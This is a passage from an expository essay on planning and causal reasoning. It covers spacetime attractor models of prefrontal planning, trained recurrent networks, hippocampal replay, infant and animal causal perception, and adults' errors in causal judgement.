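The connections between one set and the next match the map. If an animal can get from the hall to the kitchen in one move, the neuron for "hall in one move" and the neuron for "kitchen in two moves" excite each other. Neurons for the same time but different places compete, because an animal can't be in two places at once. One input represents where the animal is now, and others represent how rewarding each place will be at each future time.

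When the network has settled, the activity of each neuron is proportional to

e^(βR) × (support from one move earlier) × (support from one move later)

where R is the reward for being in that place at that time, and β sets how much rewards matter. The support from one move earlier is the total activity of the places from which the animal could have come. The support from one move later is the total activity of the places to which it could go next. Because these are multiplied together, a place stays active only if it fits with what comes before and after it. The network also scales the activities for each time so that they add up to 1.

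A grid of four squares with a wall between the bottom two is enough to show this. An animal in the top left square can go right or down, but only the top right square leads to the bottom right, where there will be food in two moves. The animal has to move every turn. The food multiplies activity by 20, which corresponds to a reward of 1 with β at about 3.

| Stage | One move from now | Two moves from now |
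|---|---|---|
| Start | Each square 0.25 | Each square 0.25 |
| First round | Top right 0.67, bottom left 0.33 | Bottom right 0.93, top left 0.07 |
| Second round | Top right 0.93, bottom left 0.07 | Bottom right 0.95, top left 0.05 |
| Settled | Top right 0.95, bottom left 0.05 | Bottom right 0.95, top left 0.05 |

In the first round, the top right and the bottom left get equal support from the present, because the animal can reach either in one move. The top right gets twice as much support from the later set (0.50 against 0.25), because two squares can follow it and only one can follow the bottom left. The top right therefore gets 0.67 and the bottom left gets 0.33. Two moves from now, the animal could be in the bottom right only by way of the top right, so the bottom right gets 0.67 × 20 = 13.3. It could be back in the top left by either route, so the top left gets 0.67 + 0.33 = 1. After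 scaling, these two values become 0.93 and 0.07.

In the second round, the food's influence reaches the first move. Support from the later set is now 0.93 + 0.07 = 1 for the top right but only 0.07 for the bottom left, so the animal should go right. The food is two moves away, but it has determined the first move without the network listing and comparing the possible paths.

The full network does this in 400 small updates before each move. Its β is 9, so a reward of 1 multiplies activity by about 8,100. If two paths are equally good, both are active at first, and then one becomes dominant. After the animal moves, the whole plan shifts forward, so what was two moves away is now one move away. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex show a similar shift.

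### Rewards that change over time

Having separate neurons for each future time is useful when rewards are available only at certain times. Jensen and colleagues give the example of someone with a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket in four. The neurons for two hours ahead get a reward input at the restaurant, those for four hours ahead get one at the cinema, and the network settles on a path that includes both.

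A successor representation has trouble with this because its stored predictions don't record when the agent will reach each place. When the goal moved, Jensen and colleagues' successor representation failed to meet it at the right place and time, while the spacetime attractor succeeded. They accept that a successor representation could also have separate entries for each time. The spacetime attractor's advantage therefore comes partly from how it represents the problem, not just from how it solves it.

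In the spacetime attractor, possible futures compete in parallel, which makes it closer to the planner that Byrnes thinks the brain has than to AlphaZero's tree search. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) describes a related network that plans routes by letting activity spread through a learned map.

Donnarumma and colleagues designed a model that, like the spacetime attractor, works out all the steps of a plan together. In their simulation of the cursor task, the possible moves for all three steps compete at the same time, and the activity for the first move rises fastest. The model also reproduces recordings from monkeys that had to remember three targets and look at them in order. These results show that such a circuit could explain the recordings, but not how a brain would come to have one, because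 the researchers designed the model's structure themselves.

### What training produced

To see whether learning could produce the same circuit, Jensen and colleagues trained five recurrent networks, each on its own maze of 16 squares. Each network had 800 units, and any unit could connect to any other. In each trial, every square had a new random reward between −1 and +1 for each moment of a six-move trip, so the best route sometimes passed up a good square to reach a better one later.

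The networks learned to give the best next move through gradient descent over about 40 million trials. The training did not require them to represent later moves, but it penalised strong connections and high activity, which encouraged economical solutions. The networks received information about the rewards only before they started moving, so they had to store what they needed.

The training labels were the optimal actions, so the networks learned to reproduce answers that something else had already worked out, as the searchless chess networks did. Jensen and colleagues chose this method because it is more stable than learning from reward. They expect learning from reward to give similar results, but they didn't test it.

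Before a trained network made its first move, a decoder could predict from the network's activity where it would be at each future step, even for starting squares that the decoder had not been trained on. The researchers then used such decoders to identify the pattern of activity that represented each place and time, and measured how strongly those patterns excited each other.

The connections between one time and the next resembled the map. Their correlation with the network's own maze averaged 0.91, compared with 0.72 for control mazes. The control figure is also high, probably because all the mazes used the same grid, and squares that are far apart are unconnected in all of them. The difference between the two figures is the evidence that the networks learned their own mazes. The researchers left out the connections between the present and the first move, since training on legal moves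 might have produced a match there by itself.

The researchers also ran a causal test in a maze where a trained network had settled on the better of two good paths. A weak push towards a single square on the other path made no difference, but a strong push switched the entire plan to that path, including steps they hadn't pushed it towards. When the push ended, the network returned to its original plan. The hand-built attractor, by contrast, could stay with the worse path. The trained network may therefore be less likely to get stuck on a poor plan.

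Networks trained on easier tasks, with a goal that stayed still or moved along a path, did not reliably learn to represent the future in this way. They also failed when tested with the changing rewards. Their solutions used weaker connections and less activity, so training seems to have produced something less demanding that was good enough for the easier tasks. Networks with too few units to learn a spacetime attractor couldn't do the harder task at all.

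If brains learn in a similar way, simple problems might not be enough to produce this circuit. A child might need problems in which the right action depends on when she acts, and a large enough network to learn from them.

### Closing a road without rewiring

Changing connections takes time, so Jensen and colleagues tested whether a planner whose connections copy a map could still cope with a closed road. They trained networks on a different maze in every trial, with the wall positions as an extra input. The connections stayed fixed after training, but the networks did nearly as well as ones trained in a single maze.

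These networks represented moves between squares as well as the squares themselves. When a wall blocked a move, the input for that wall suppressed the neural pattern for the move, and the networks planned with the remaining moves. A network like this only needs to learn the moves that are possible in at least one of the mazes, because the wall inputs rule out those that are blocked in the current maze.

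This is an example of meta-learning, in which slow training produces a network that can adapt quickly through its activity while its connections stay the same. In 2018 Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex works this way, together with connected parts of the striatum and thalamus. In their theory, learning from reward gradually changes the connections over many tasks. The resulting circuit can then adjust to a new task within a few attempts, too fast for gradual changes to its connections to explain.

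The theory blurs the distinction between learning a particular plan and learning how to plan. A woman who finds her usual road closed may choose another at once, without any lasting change in her brain, but her ability to do so could have come from years of earlier learning. Quick adaptation in an adult is therefore poor evidence that the planning procedure is built in.

### The reviewers' objections

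The journal eLife published two anonymous reviews with an earlier version of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*. Both reviewers liked much of the work but raised some serious doubts.

Two reviewers questioned whether the network is really an attractor. The first thought the trained networks ran too briefly to show self-sustaining activity, and the second asked whether a plan would last without continuing input. According to the final version, the hand-built network's stable patterns depend on its inputs. If the reward input stops, the plan fades into a vague spread of activity around the current location.

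So the hand-built network isn't an attractor in the way a memory can be, because its pattern doesn't persist after the cause is gone. The trained networks did keep their plans after the reward input ended. They also ran for 50 to 70 updates before the first move, 10 to 14 times the time constant that sets how fast their units respond, which seems long enough for connections between units to matter.

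The first reviewer also objected that the reward inputs might already contain most of the plan. If the network receives information about which places will be good at which times, it may have little left to work out. This objection is only partly fair, because the network still has to combine that information with which squares the animal can reach in time, and determine whether a small reward now is better than a large one later. But in ordinary life, knowing where and when the rewards will be is often the hard part.

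Jensen and colleagues reply that they deliberately studied planning with known rewards, and that information about rewards could come from several sources. A chess player knows what checkmate looks like. Someone might remember that tomorrow is a friend's birthday, notice that there is only one egg left, and realise that she has to get to the shop before it closes. In the second example, a lot of reasoning happens before the spacetime attractor gets its input.

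The second reviewer considered the short plans the most important limitation. The main experiments used six moves on 16 squares. In further simulations, the hand-built network reliably planned 15 moves in a larger maze, but only when there was no noise and the distance to the goal was known in advance. Jensen and colleagues also connected two of these networks, one to plan the route between regions and one to plan the steps within each region. This allowed much longer trips, though the researchers had divided the maze into regions themselves.

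The number of situations may be a bigger problem than the number of moves. The hand-built network has a neuron for every place at every time, which is manageable for a maze. In four-in-a-row, each place would be an entire board position, and there are far too many positions for each to have its own neurons. To plan in games like this, a brain would need to represent positions by their parts or use a different method. Jensen and colleagues think attractors could handle familiar surroundings while a slower, step-by-step search deals with new ones.

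Finally, the second reviewer wondered whether the match was specific, since any network that has to act over a fixed number of steps might develop activity that reflects time. The best evidence against this is that the networks trained on easier tasks also had to act over several steps but didn't reliably learn the same representation. The match in the connections and the effect of the push are also more specific than a general representation of time would predict. Still, the researchers looked for one particular design, so the networks may also contain other mechanisms.

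### Replay in the hippocampus

Other models, inspired by the hippocampus, use the step-by-step simulation that the spacetime attractor avoids. The hippocampus is a brain structure important for memory and navigation, and it contains neurons that each fire when a rat is in a particular place. When the rat pauses, these neurons sometimes fire in quick succession along a route, which neuroscientists call replay. In 2022 Widloski and Foster reported that rats' replays reroute around barriers whose positions change, which suggests that replay can follow the current map and doesn't just repeat old journeys.

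Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, gave a recurrent network a similar ability. At each step, the network could either move through a maze or perform a rollout of up to eight imagined moves. It chose imagined moves the same way it chose real ones, and used a learned world model to predict where they would lead. It then received the imagined sequence as input, along with a prediction of whether that sequence reached the goal.

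The researchers supplied the rollouts but not the rules for using them. A real move took 400 milliseconds of simulated time and a rollout took 120. Each round of the task lasted 20 seconds, so each rollout left less time to collect rewards. The network learned from reward when a rollout was worth the delay. After training, it used rollouts on about 30% of its steps.

Ninety-four people did the same task online, finding a hidden reward in a small maze and then returning to it from a series of random starting places. They thought for longer when they were far from the goal and before the first move of each trip, and the networks performed more rollouts in the same situations. This is good evidence that people adjust how much they think to how useful thinking will be, and that a network can learn to do so. It is weaker evidence that people use rollouts, because many planning methods would take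 longer when the goal is far away.

The researchers then compared the rollouts with replays recorded from rats in a similar maze. The two closely resembled each other, both in the routes they followed and in how they related to behaviour. The researchers interpret the network as the prefrontal cortex and its world model as the hippocampus. On this interpretation, the prefrontal cortex starts a replay, and the result changes its activity and so the animal's next choice.

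The rollouts resemble replay partly because the researchers modelled them on it, so the informative result is how the network learned to use them. But replay may also help the brain store a map, or improve habits during rest so that the animal doesn't need to plan later. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the brain might even use replay to learn the connections of a spacetime attractor. The attractor needs a copy of the map between each pair of neighbouring times, and the brain could learn all of these copies by replaying the same journeys.

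The network also needed far more practice than people did. It trained on eight million rounds, or about five years of continuous play at 20 seconds a round. People could do the task as soon as they had read the instructions. They had years of other experience, and perhaps some built-in help, but the comparison of thinking times can't show how much each contributed.

### Learning what to think about

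A person who is planning also has to decide what to think about. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, give the example of someone wondering whether to buy popcorn at the cinema. She could recall how it tasted last time, imagine the queue, or compare the price with what she paid before. Each might help her decide but takes time.

Their network can choose between real actions and mental ones. A mental action sends a request to a separate module, which they call an information generator, and the module returns useful information, such as a memory or the result of an imagined move. Each request carries a small penalty. The network learns from reward which requests to make and when to stop, so it has more control over its internal computation than the 2024 network, which could choose only whether to perform another rollout.

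Chen and colleagues first tested it on choices between two or three snacks. In this task, each request returns a noisy estimate of how good one snack is. The network learned to request estimates for snacks it had sampled less, and to concentrate on the best two. People's eye movements show a similar pattern. At first people look at the worst of three snacks about as often as chance would predict, but they soon look at it less.

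The network's activity also resembled recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. While monkeys chose between two pictures, activity in this area alternated between representing the value of one option and the value of the other. It more often represented the option that the monkey went on to choose, and it switched more on trials where the monkey chose badly. The network showed the same patterns, although nobody had trained it to match the recordings.

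In a task that required several steps, the network learned a strategy that resembles best-first search, the method used in the model of how people play four-in-a-row. The network also reproduced important patterns in people's eye movements. People may therefore search selectively because they have learned which thoughts are worth having, rather than because their brains contain a fixed rule for searching.

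Chen and colleagues report that the network also captures activity seen in the human hippocampus and prefrontal cortex while people imagine one step after another. This suggests that something like rats' replay may take part in human planning. But the network didn't learn to simulate, because the information generator did that for it. The match therefore supports the idea that people learn to control a simulator, and leaves open where the simulator comes from.

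### Which parts each model had to learn

The models differ in how much of the planner the researchers supplied:

| Part of the planner | Hand-built spacetime attractor | Networks trained on changing rewards | 2024 rollout network | Network that chooses computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Supplied, as connections | Learned | Learned | Supplied in the information generator |
| Simulating what follows | Supplied | Learned | Supplied | Supplied |
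| Control of what to consider | Supplied, and all paths compete at once | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Evaluation | Rewards supplied, with fixed rules for combining them | Rewards supplied, combining them learned | Learned | Information supplied, combining it learned |
| Choice of action | Supplied | Learned from optimal actions | Learned from reward | Learned from reward |

The networks trained on changing rewards learned the most parts of a planner, but they needed a teacher that supplied the best moves. The last two networks learned from reward, but the researchers gave them a way to simulate. None of these models learned a complete planner from reward alone. The Sokoban network came closer, helped by a grid that suited its puzzle.

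### Why the match doesn't settle where the circuit came from

The trained networks show that learning could produce a circuit like the spacetime attractor, because before training they had no neurons assigned to future times, no map in their connections and no rule for combining rewards. This counts against the argument that such an orderly circuit must be built in.

As with the strategies for following the hidden ball, evolution could have found the same efficient solution, so the match doesn't show that brains have to learn the circuit. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, where several of the researchers work, points out that the theory relies on basic computations also found in the rest of the cortex and in simpler invertebrate brains. Evolution therefore had similar circuits to adapt.

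A person has to learn at least the connections that match the layout of a particular town, because no genome could contain that layout. The genome could still provide separate groups of neurons for different future times, make neurons for different places compete, and direct information about rewards to the right groups. A child with these features in place would have to learn only the map. She would then plan with a built-in method and a learned world model, as MuZero does, though MuZero's method is very different.

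Nobody has yet shown that the prefrontal cortex is a spacetime attractor. Jensen and colleagues say that existing data don't allow a direct test. The recordings of whole sequences inspired the design, so they can't also count as strong support for it. One new prediction is that neurons representing neighbouring places at consecutive times should influence each other, in a pattern that follows the map. Another is that if researchers stimulate the neurons for a certain place three moves ahead, the animal should tend to be in that place three moves later.

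Young animals would provide better evidence of the layout's origin than adults, because adults that passed both tests would already have had a lot of practice. Separate groups of neurons for future times would favour a built-in layout if they were present before an animal had carried out many sequences of its own, but would favour learning if they appeared only after practice with rewards that change over time, as in the trained networks.

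## What people are born with and what they get wrong about causes

A planner in a maze can learn what its moves do by trying them, but people often have to judge what an action will do from events they have only watched. Studies of infants, animals and adults' mistakes provide some evidence about whether the brain has anything built in for this.

### Seeing and doing

Causal identification means separating an action's effect from other influences. For example, suppose there are 100 younger and 100 older patients. The younger patients each have an 80% chance of taking a drug and a 70% chance of recovering. The older patients each have a 20% chance of taking it and a 30% chance of recovering. The drug has no effect.

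| Patients | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Didn't take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80 | 56 | 20 | 14 |
| Older | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 62 | 100 | 38 |

Of the patients who took the drug, 62% recovered, compared with 38% of the others. Yet if a doctor gave the drug to all 200, 50% would recover, and 50% would also recover if she gave it to nobody. The adjustment formula gives this answer without an experiment:

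P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here x is whether a patient takes the drug, y is whether she recovers, z is her age group, and the sum runs over the age groups. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses "do(x)" to mean that someone sets x from outside instead of observing it. The formula gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. The misleading 62% comes from weighting the same two recovery rates differently, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, because 80% of the people who happened to take the drug were younger.

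The formula works only if age is the right thing to adjust for, and the table can't show whether it is. Suppose the first two rows instead stood for patients whose fever did or didn't go down after treatment, and the drug brought the fevers down. Every number could stay the same, but the drug would now really raise recovery from 38% to 62%, and adjusting for fever would hide the benefit.

Waldmann and Hagmayer (2001) point out that many correlations, such as the one between barometer readings and storms, have no causal meaning. Timing can help someone learning what a drug does, since a patient's age comes before the drug and a falling fever comes after it. Giving the drug to people chosen at random would help more. The learner might also start with some assumptions about causes.

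### What infants see in a collision

Byrnes guessed that causality isn't built in, but infants seem to notice one kind of cause very early. The psychologist Albert Michotte showed adults films in which one shape moves up to another and stops, and the second immediately moves off. Adults say they see the first shape launch the second, although nothing on the screen pushes anything. This impression largely disappears if there is a pause before the second shape moves.

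In 1987 Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble showed six-month-olds a film of one shape appearing to push another until the infants lost interest, then ran it backwards. This reversed the direction of motion and also swapped the shapes' roles, so the one that had pushed was now pushed. Other infants saw a film with a pause in the middle, so neither shape seemed to push the other, and running it backwards reversed only the direction. The infants who had seen the push regained more interest after the reversal, as expected if they had noticed which shape was the cause.

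Bélanger and Desrochers (2001), in *Can 6-month-old infants process causality in different types of causal events?*, also concluded that six-month-olds can recognise causality in launching films. Kominsky, Li and Carey (2022), in *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, describe signs as early as three months, when infants show surprise if an object changes before a person reaching for it touches it.

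It is less clear whether infants perceive a cause or only a pattern of movement. Leslie's earlier experiments suggested that infants of about 30 weeks might be responding to how continuous the movement is in space and time. The reversed films addressed this well, because a launch is just as continuous backwards as forwards. But in other films, one shape moved off as another approached, without contact. Six-month-olds reacted more when a reversal swapped the shapes' roles, while younger infants reacted about equally whether it did or not. The ability may therefore develop during the first six months. This could be due to maturation or to learning, since infants of that age have already seen many objects collide.

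Even if infants are born with this ability, it depends on contact and timing, so it wouldn't tell them whether a drug works. It could still give them a useful start. The computer model that learned to recognise hands began with a detector for one object setting another in motion, and a child with something similar would know which events to pay attention to.

### Blickets

Older children can find causes that they can't see in the movement of objects. Alison Gopnik and colleagues used a machine called a blicket detector, which lights up and plays music when certain objects are on it. They told children that "blickets make the machine go" and then asked which objects were blickets. *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* describes two of the demonstrations:

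| Demonstration | Object A alone | Object B alone | Both together | Children's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | On | Off | On, on | Only A is a blicket |
| Two causes | On, on, on | Off, on, on | Not shown | Both are blickets |

In both demonstrations, the machine came on all three times that A was on it and two of the three times that B was. A child who only counted how often each object went with the music would give the same answer both times. The children instead seemed to take A into account when they judged B, much as the adjustment formula accounts for age in estimating the drug's effect.

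A simpler rule would also work here, which is to call something a blicket if it has ever set off the machine by itself. That rule fails if A and B set off the machine together and A then doesn't set it off alone. B must be the blicket, although nobody has tried it alone. *Investigating the development of causal inference by studying variability* reports that most two-year-olds can make this inference, but most 19-month-olds can't. The inference resembles the process of elimination that one-year-olds may already use when an object disappears into a cup.

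The inference also depends on the assumption that one object is enough to activate the machine, which might need both at once. *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* describes tasks in which people choose their own tests and must consider both how the machine works and which blocks are blickets. Children might be born expecting a single cause to be enough, or they might have learned to expect this from light switches and toys.

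Psychologists also disagree about what kind of learning produces such answers. In Bayesian accounts, a person considers several possible explanations and revises how likely each one is when new evidence comes in. In many associative accounts, she forms links between objects that appeared together, so learning about one changes how she judges the other. Carroll, Cheng and Lu (2013) point out that the two kinds of account explain many of the same results.

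The blicket experiments leave out the hardest part of causal identification, because the experimenter decides what goes on the machine and so there is no hidden influence like age. Schulz, Kushnir and Gopnik (2007) connect causal learning with intervention in *Learning From Doing*. A child who can intervene, or watch someone else do so, often doesn't need the adjustment formula.

### Rats that heard a sound or made one

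An experiment with rats is closer to the drug example. Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, taught rats that a light was followed by a sound and also by food. If a rat later hears the sound, it can infer that the light probably came on and that food is coming. But if the rat causes the sound by pressing a lever, the sound is no evidence that the light came on. The light corresponds to age, the sound to the drug, and the food to recovery.

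In an experiment by Blaisdell and colleagues, rats expected food when they heard a sound, but not when they made the sound themselves. The researchers concluded that associative theories couldn't explain this, because a learned link between the sound and food should make the rats expect food no matter what produced the sound. They also reported that rats made suitable predictions after learning other causal arrangements. If they are right, an animal doesn't need language or schooling to distinguish observing an event from causing it. Blaisdell and Waldmann (2011) note that psychologists think a successful agent needs to represent the causes in its surroundings accurately. If so, natural selection could favor such an ability.

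One possible explanation is that a rat pressing a lever is too busy to look for food, but this wouldn't by itself explain results that depend on the causal arrangement. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) argue that the 2006 experiment treated a lever press like any other possible cause, so it didn't show that rats regard their own actions as interventions. In *The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats*, Leising, Wong and colleagues tried to show that actions do have a special role. Bowers and Timberlake reply that this claim depends on a doubtful assumption about when rats would see a new event as the cause of the sound that follows it.

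Savanah, in *Can Rats Reason?*, explains that the dispute matters to philosophers because an animal that reasons must have concepts and, on some views, must also be conscious of itself. Even if rats clearly succeeded, their ability could be either built in or learned. An adult rat has acted on its surroundings all its life, so it could have learned that the sounds it makes itself are poor signs of anything else.

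### Where adults go wrong

Adults also distinguish seeing from doing, though not perfectly. Davis and Rehder, in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, describe a 2005 experiment in which people learned about an imaginary illness that affected the levels of several substances in the blood. When people observed that one substance was high, they used it to predict the level of another substance with the same cause. They did this much less when a doctor had raised the first substance with an injection. By the correct calculation, they shouldn't have done it at all in that case.

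People make a similar mistake when no one intervenes. Suppose flu causes fever and coughing independently. Once a doctor knows that a patient has flu, learning that the patient has a cough shouldn't change her estimate of the chance of fever. Yet people in experiments usually judge the second effect more likely when the first is present. This is called an independence violation or a Markov violation. In two studies that Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie published in 2016, the differences were 19 and 13 percentage points.

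People also make too little use of what psychologists call explaining away or discounting. Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, define it as the presence of one cause casting doubt on another. Suppose a woman sleeps badly on half of all nights and misses lunch on half of all days. Each of these gives her a headache half the time, and other causes give her one on 30% of days. Over 4,000 days, this would happen:

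| What happened | Headache | No headache |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 300 | 700 |
| Slept badly | 650 | 350 |
| Missed lunch | 650 | 350 |
| Both | 825 | 175 |

If we know only that she has a headache, the chance that she slept badly is 61% (1,475 of 2,425 days). If we also learn that she missed lunch, the chance falls to 56%, because the missed lunch alone may explain the headache. If we learn instead that she had lunch, it rises to 68%. People tend to adjust their answers too little or not at all.

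Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, ask whether giving people examples to learn from would eliminate these errors. Davis and Rehder cite several studies, including Rottman and Hastie (2016), in which examples did not eliminate them.

Some apparent errors may be sensible. For example, a flu patient without a cough might have a mild case, which would make a fever less likely too. But Davis and Rehder point out that some of the errors remain when the causes and effects are called A and B and people have no such knowledge to draw on.

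### Imagining a few cases

Davis and Rehder think people answer these questions by imagining particular cases and seeing how often something happens in them. Their model, the mutation sampler, works like this:

1. Start with a case in which everything is present or everything is absent.
2. Consider changing one thing about it.
3. Divide the probability of the changed case by that of the current one. If the result is 1 or more, switch to the changed case. If it is less than 1, switch with that probability.
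4. Count the case that is now in mind, even if it is the same as before.
5. After about a dozen cases, answer from the counts.

For example, changing "both, with a headache" to "slept badly, with a headache" gives 650/825, or 0.79, so the person makes this change 79% of the time. A random number decides whether she does. These are the first six steps of a run that Davis and Rehder work through, applied to the headaches:

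| Case in mind | Possible change | Ratio | Random number | Change made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slept badly, missed lunch, headache | She had lunch | 0.79 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Slept badly, headache | No headache | 0.54 | 0.74 | No |
| Slept badly, headache | She missed lunch | 1.27 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Slept badly, missed lunch, headache | No headache | 0.21 | 0.56 | No |
| Slept badly, missed lunch, headache | She had lunch | 0.79 | 0.38 | Yes |
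| Slept badly, headache | She slept well | 0.46 | 0.11 | Yes |

The run ends with a headache on a day when she slept well and had lunch. Of the seven cases, three include a missed lunch, and she slept badly in all three. She also slept badly in three of the other four. Someone who stopped here would put the chance of bad sleep at 100% if she missed lunch and 75% if she didn't. The correct answers are 56% and 68%, so they would wrongly conclude that bad sleep is more likely when she misses lunch.

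The counts would match the true probabilities over thousands of cases, but when there are only a few, too many of them resemble the starting point, in which everything is present or everything is absent. Causes and effects then seem to go together more than they do, which produces both independence violations and weak explaining away.

Davis and Rehder compared the sampler with the exact calculation using earlier results from 690 people in 19 experimental conditions. The sampler fitted better in all 19, even after a penalty for having an extra adjustable quantity. They also asked 120 students to distribute 50 pennies among the eight possible combinations of three things, to show how common they expected each to be. When two causes shared an effect, the students put more pennies on "all present" and "all absent" than the exact calculation would, as the sampler predicts. When one cause had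 two effects, the sampler's advantage was too small to make up for the penalty.

### Changing one link at a time

In the headache example, the person already knows what causes what. When she has to find this out, an exact method quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Three variables can form 25 causal diagrams without loops, four can form 543, and five 29,281.

Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, propose that people keep a single diagram of causes in mind and repair it piece by piece, as sailors might rebuild a ship at sea. Each time people get new evidence, they reconsider one link at a time, leaving the others unchanged, and stop after a step or two. If the diagram has changed, they forget the evidence that led to the change and start collecting evidence again.

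To test this, the researchers gave people devices with three or four parts. People could switch any part on or off, see which others came on, and draw arrows to show what caused what. In one experiment, they had to redraw the whole diagram from scratch after every test. Even so, they changed an average of only 0.92 links at a time on the three-part devices. A learner that picked each new diagram according to its probability given all the evidence would have changed 1.47.

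When the first part switched on the second and the second switched on the third, many people wrongly added an arrow from the first part straight to the third. To test for that arrow, they had to switch the first part on while holding the second off, and they often failed to do this. People can therefore mistake an indirect influence for a direct one even when they are free to run their own experiments.

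Piecemeal repair gave the best overall account of 370 people's answers, but individuals varied widely. It was the best fit for 85 of them. Another 102 seemed to keep their diagram until something surprised them and then choose a new one, and 80 drew an arrow from whatever they had switched on to whatever came on. The exact calculation was the best fit for only 28.

### Too few samples or learned habits

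One explanation for adults' errors is that the brain has a sound built-in algorithm but runs it for only a few steps. Another is that people learned to judge causes from everyday life, where two effects of the same cause often go together for some further reason. For example, a flu patient with a bad cough probably has a severe case, so their other symptoms are likely to be bad too. Someone who learned from such patients would wrongly expect the same pattern in a laboratory puzzle.

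If people make errors because they imagine too few cases, they should make more errors when they are in a hurry. In one experiment, a deadline made no difference to independence violations. Davis and Rehder reply that the task was complicated and the deadline may have allowed too much time, so the result is only weak evidence against their account.

The way answers vary is better evidence for sampling. Because each run of the sampler involves random choices, the same person should give different answers to the same question. Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, found variation within individuals that wasn't just noise, and an extended version of the sampler fitted it better than the other models they tried. But a learned process could also be random, so this variation doesn't show whether people are born with the method or learn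 it.

In one study, independence violations and weak explaining away disappeared when people saw examples without a verbal description of the causes. Davis and Rehder suggest that people who have seen examples can start from a case they remember, while a description makes them think of "all present" or "all absent". The result also fits learned habits, if those habits mainly affect how people interpret statements such as "A causes B".

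Davis and Rehder propose a test that might separate the two explanations. Suppose A causes B, and B prevents C. The natural starting cases would be A and B without C, or C alone. If people start from these, learning that A is present should make them think C *less* likely, even when they already know that B is present. A simple habit of expecting things to go together would make them think C more likely. If people do wrongly judge C less likely, that would favour sampling over the habit, but they could still have learned to sample through years of imagining what might happen.

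## Whether causal reasoning can be learned from experience

Six-month-olds seem to notice which of two shapes launched the other. They might learn the abstract idea of causation within a few months, if general principles are easier to learn than they look, so its early appearance does not prove that it is built in.

### Learning the principle before the details

Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, asked how quickly a perfect reasoner could discover what causes are like in general while still working out what causes what. Their simulated learner has a causal diagram for each system it watches, such as a toy or an appliance, and a theory about what all the diagrams have in common. Each observation can change both the diagram and the theory.

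A theory combines up to five of eleven candidate laws. One law is that everything is directly connected to everything else, and another is that nothing influences anything. In the correct theory, some variables are interventions, which nothing else in the system influences. Each intervention directly affects at most one other variable, and a visible feature identifies the interventions. The learner began with 691 theories, all equally likely, and 543 possible causal diagrams for each system of four variables.

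With 50 systems to watch, the learner usually found the correct theory after fewer than 30 observations of each, before it had worked out most of the diagrams. After about 60, it was as good at finding the diagrams as a learner that had started with the correct theory. Goodman and colleagues call this the blessing of abstraction. The review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) uses this idea to help explain how people learn so much from so little data.

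The learner works out the theory before the diagrams because every system provides evidence about the theory, while only one system provides evidence about each diagram. Suppose the observations of one system favour the correct theory by only 1.2 to 1. Fifty such systems together favour it by 1.2^50 to 1, or about 9,100 to 1, even if every diagram is still uncertain. For the same total number of observations, learning was therefore fastest when they came from many systems and very slow when they came from only five.

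An infant sees and handles many different things, so she could learn an idea of cause early enough for it to look inborn. But the simulated learner also started with a lot: a logical language for stating theories, a way to weigh them against evidence, and the assumption that influence has a direction and doesn't run in loops. It also needed some clue to which events were interventions. Without one, it learned extremely slowly, but two features that each picked out only a quarter of the interventions worked nearly as well as a perfect clue.

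A child might get such clues from the feeling of having done something herself, from recognising other people's actions, or from seeing one object launch another. Goodman and colleagues call this view "minimal nativism" because it combines powerful general learning with only a few simple built-in detectors.

The simulation shows that the evidence is sufficient, but not that an infant could use it. It compared every theory with every diagram, which would be impractical for larger systems. The logical language also resembles Fodor's language of thought, so the learner had something built in that many people think a child has to learn.

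### A network that learned to run experiments

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, gave an early demonstration using a recurrent network of 192 units that learned from reward and had no concept of cause built into its design. In each round, the network faced a new system of five variables, one of them always hidden, and had four steps to collect information. In the main version, it could set one visible variable to 5 at each step and observe the other visible ones.

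In the quiz that followed, the environment set one visible variable to −5, and the network had to choose the variable with the highest value. Its reward was the value of the variable it chose. Random choices would earn −1.25 on average, and just avoiding the variable at −5 would earn about 0. To earn more, the network had to predict the effects of the change. The researchers tested it on 408 systems that it had not been trained on, even in relabelled form. They kept its weights fixed, so it had to work out each new system through its activity, as in other examples of meta-learning.

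The researchers compared versions with different kinds of information:

- One version couldn't intervene, but could ask to see cases in which a chosen variable happened to be 5. It earned more than the best possible strategy based only on correlations. The advantage appeared only when the variable changed in the quiz had causes of its own, which is when seeing and doing give different answers.
- The version that could intervene did better than the watching version when a hidden variable affected both the changed variable and others.
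- Another version had to say what would have happened in the previous step if a different variable had been changed. It learned to take account of the chance variation in that particular step.

In each case, a network that chose its own tests did better than one given random tests, so the first network had also learned from reward which tests were useful.

The watching version may have succeeded partly because of how the researchers generated the systems. To prevent loops, they put the variables in a fixed order and let influence run only from earlier ones to later ones. The network could have learned this regularity during training, and it would have helped a lot, because correlations alone usually aren't enough to tell which way an influence runs.

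### Why watching isn't enough

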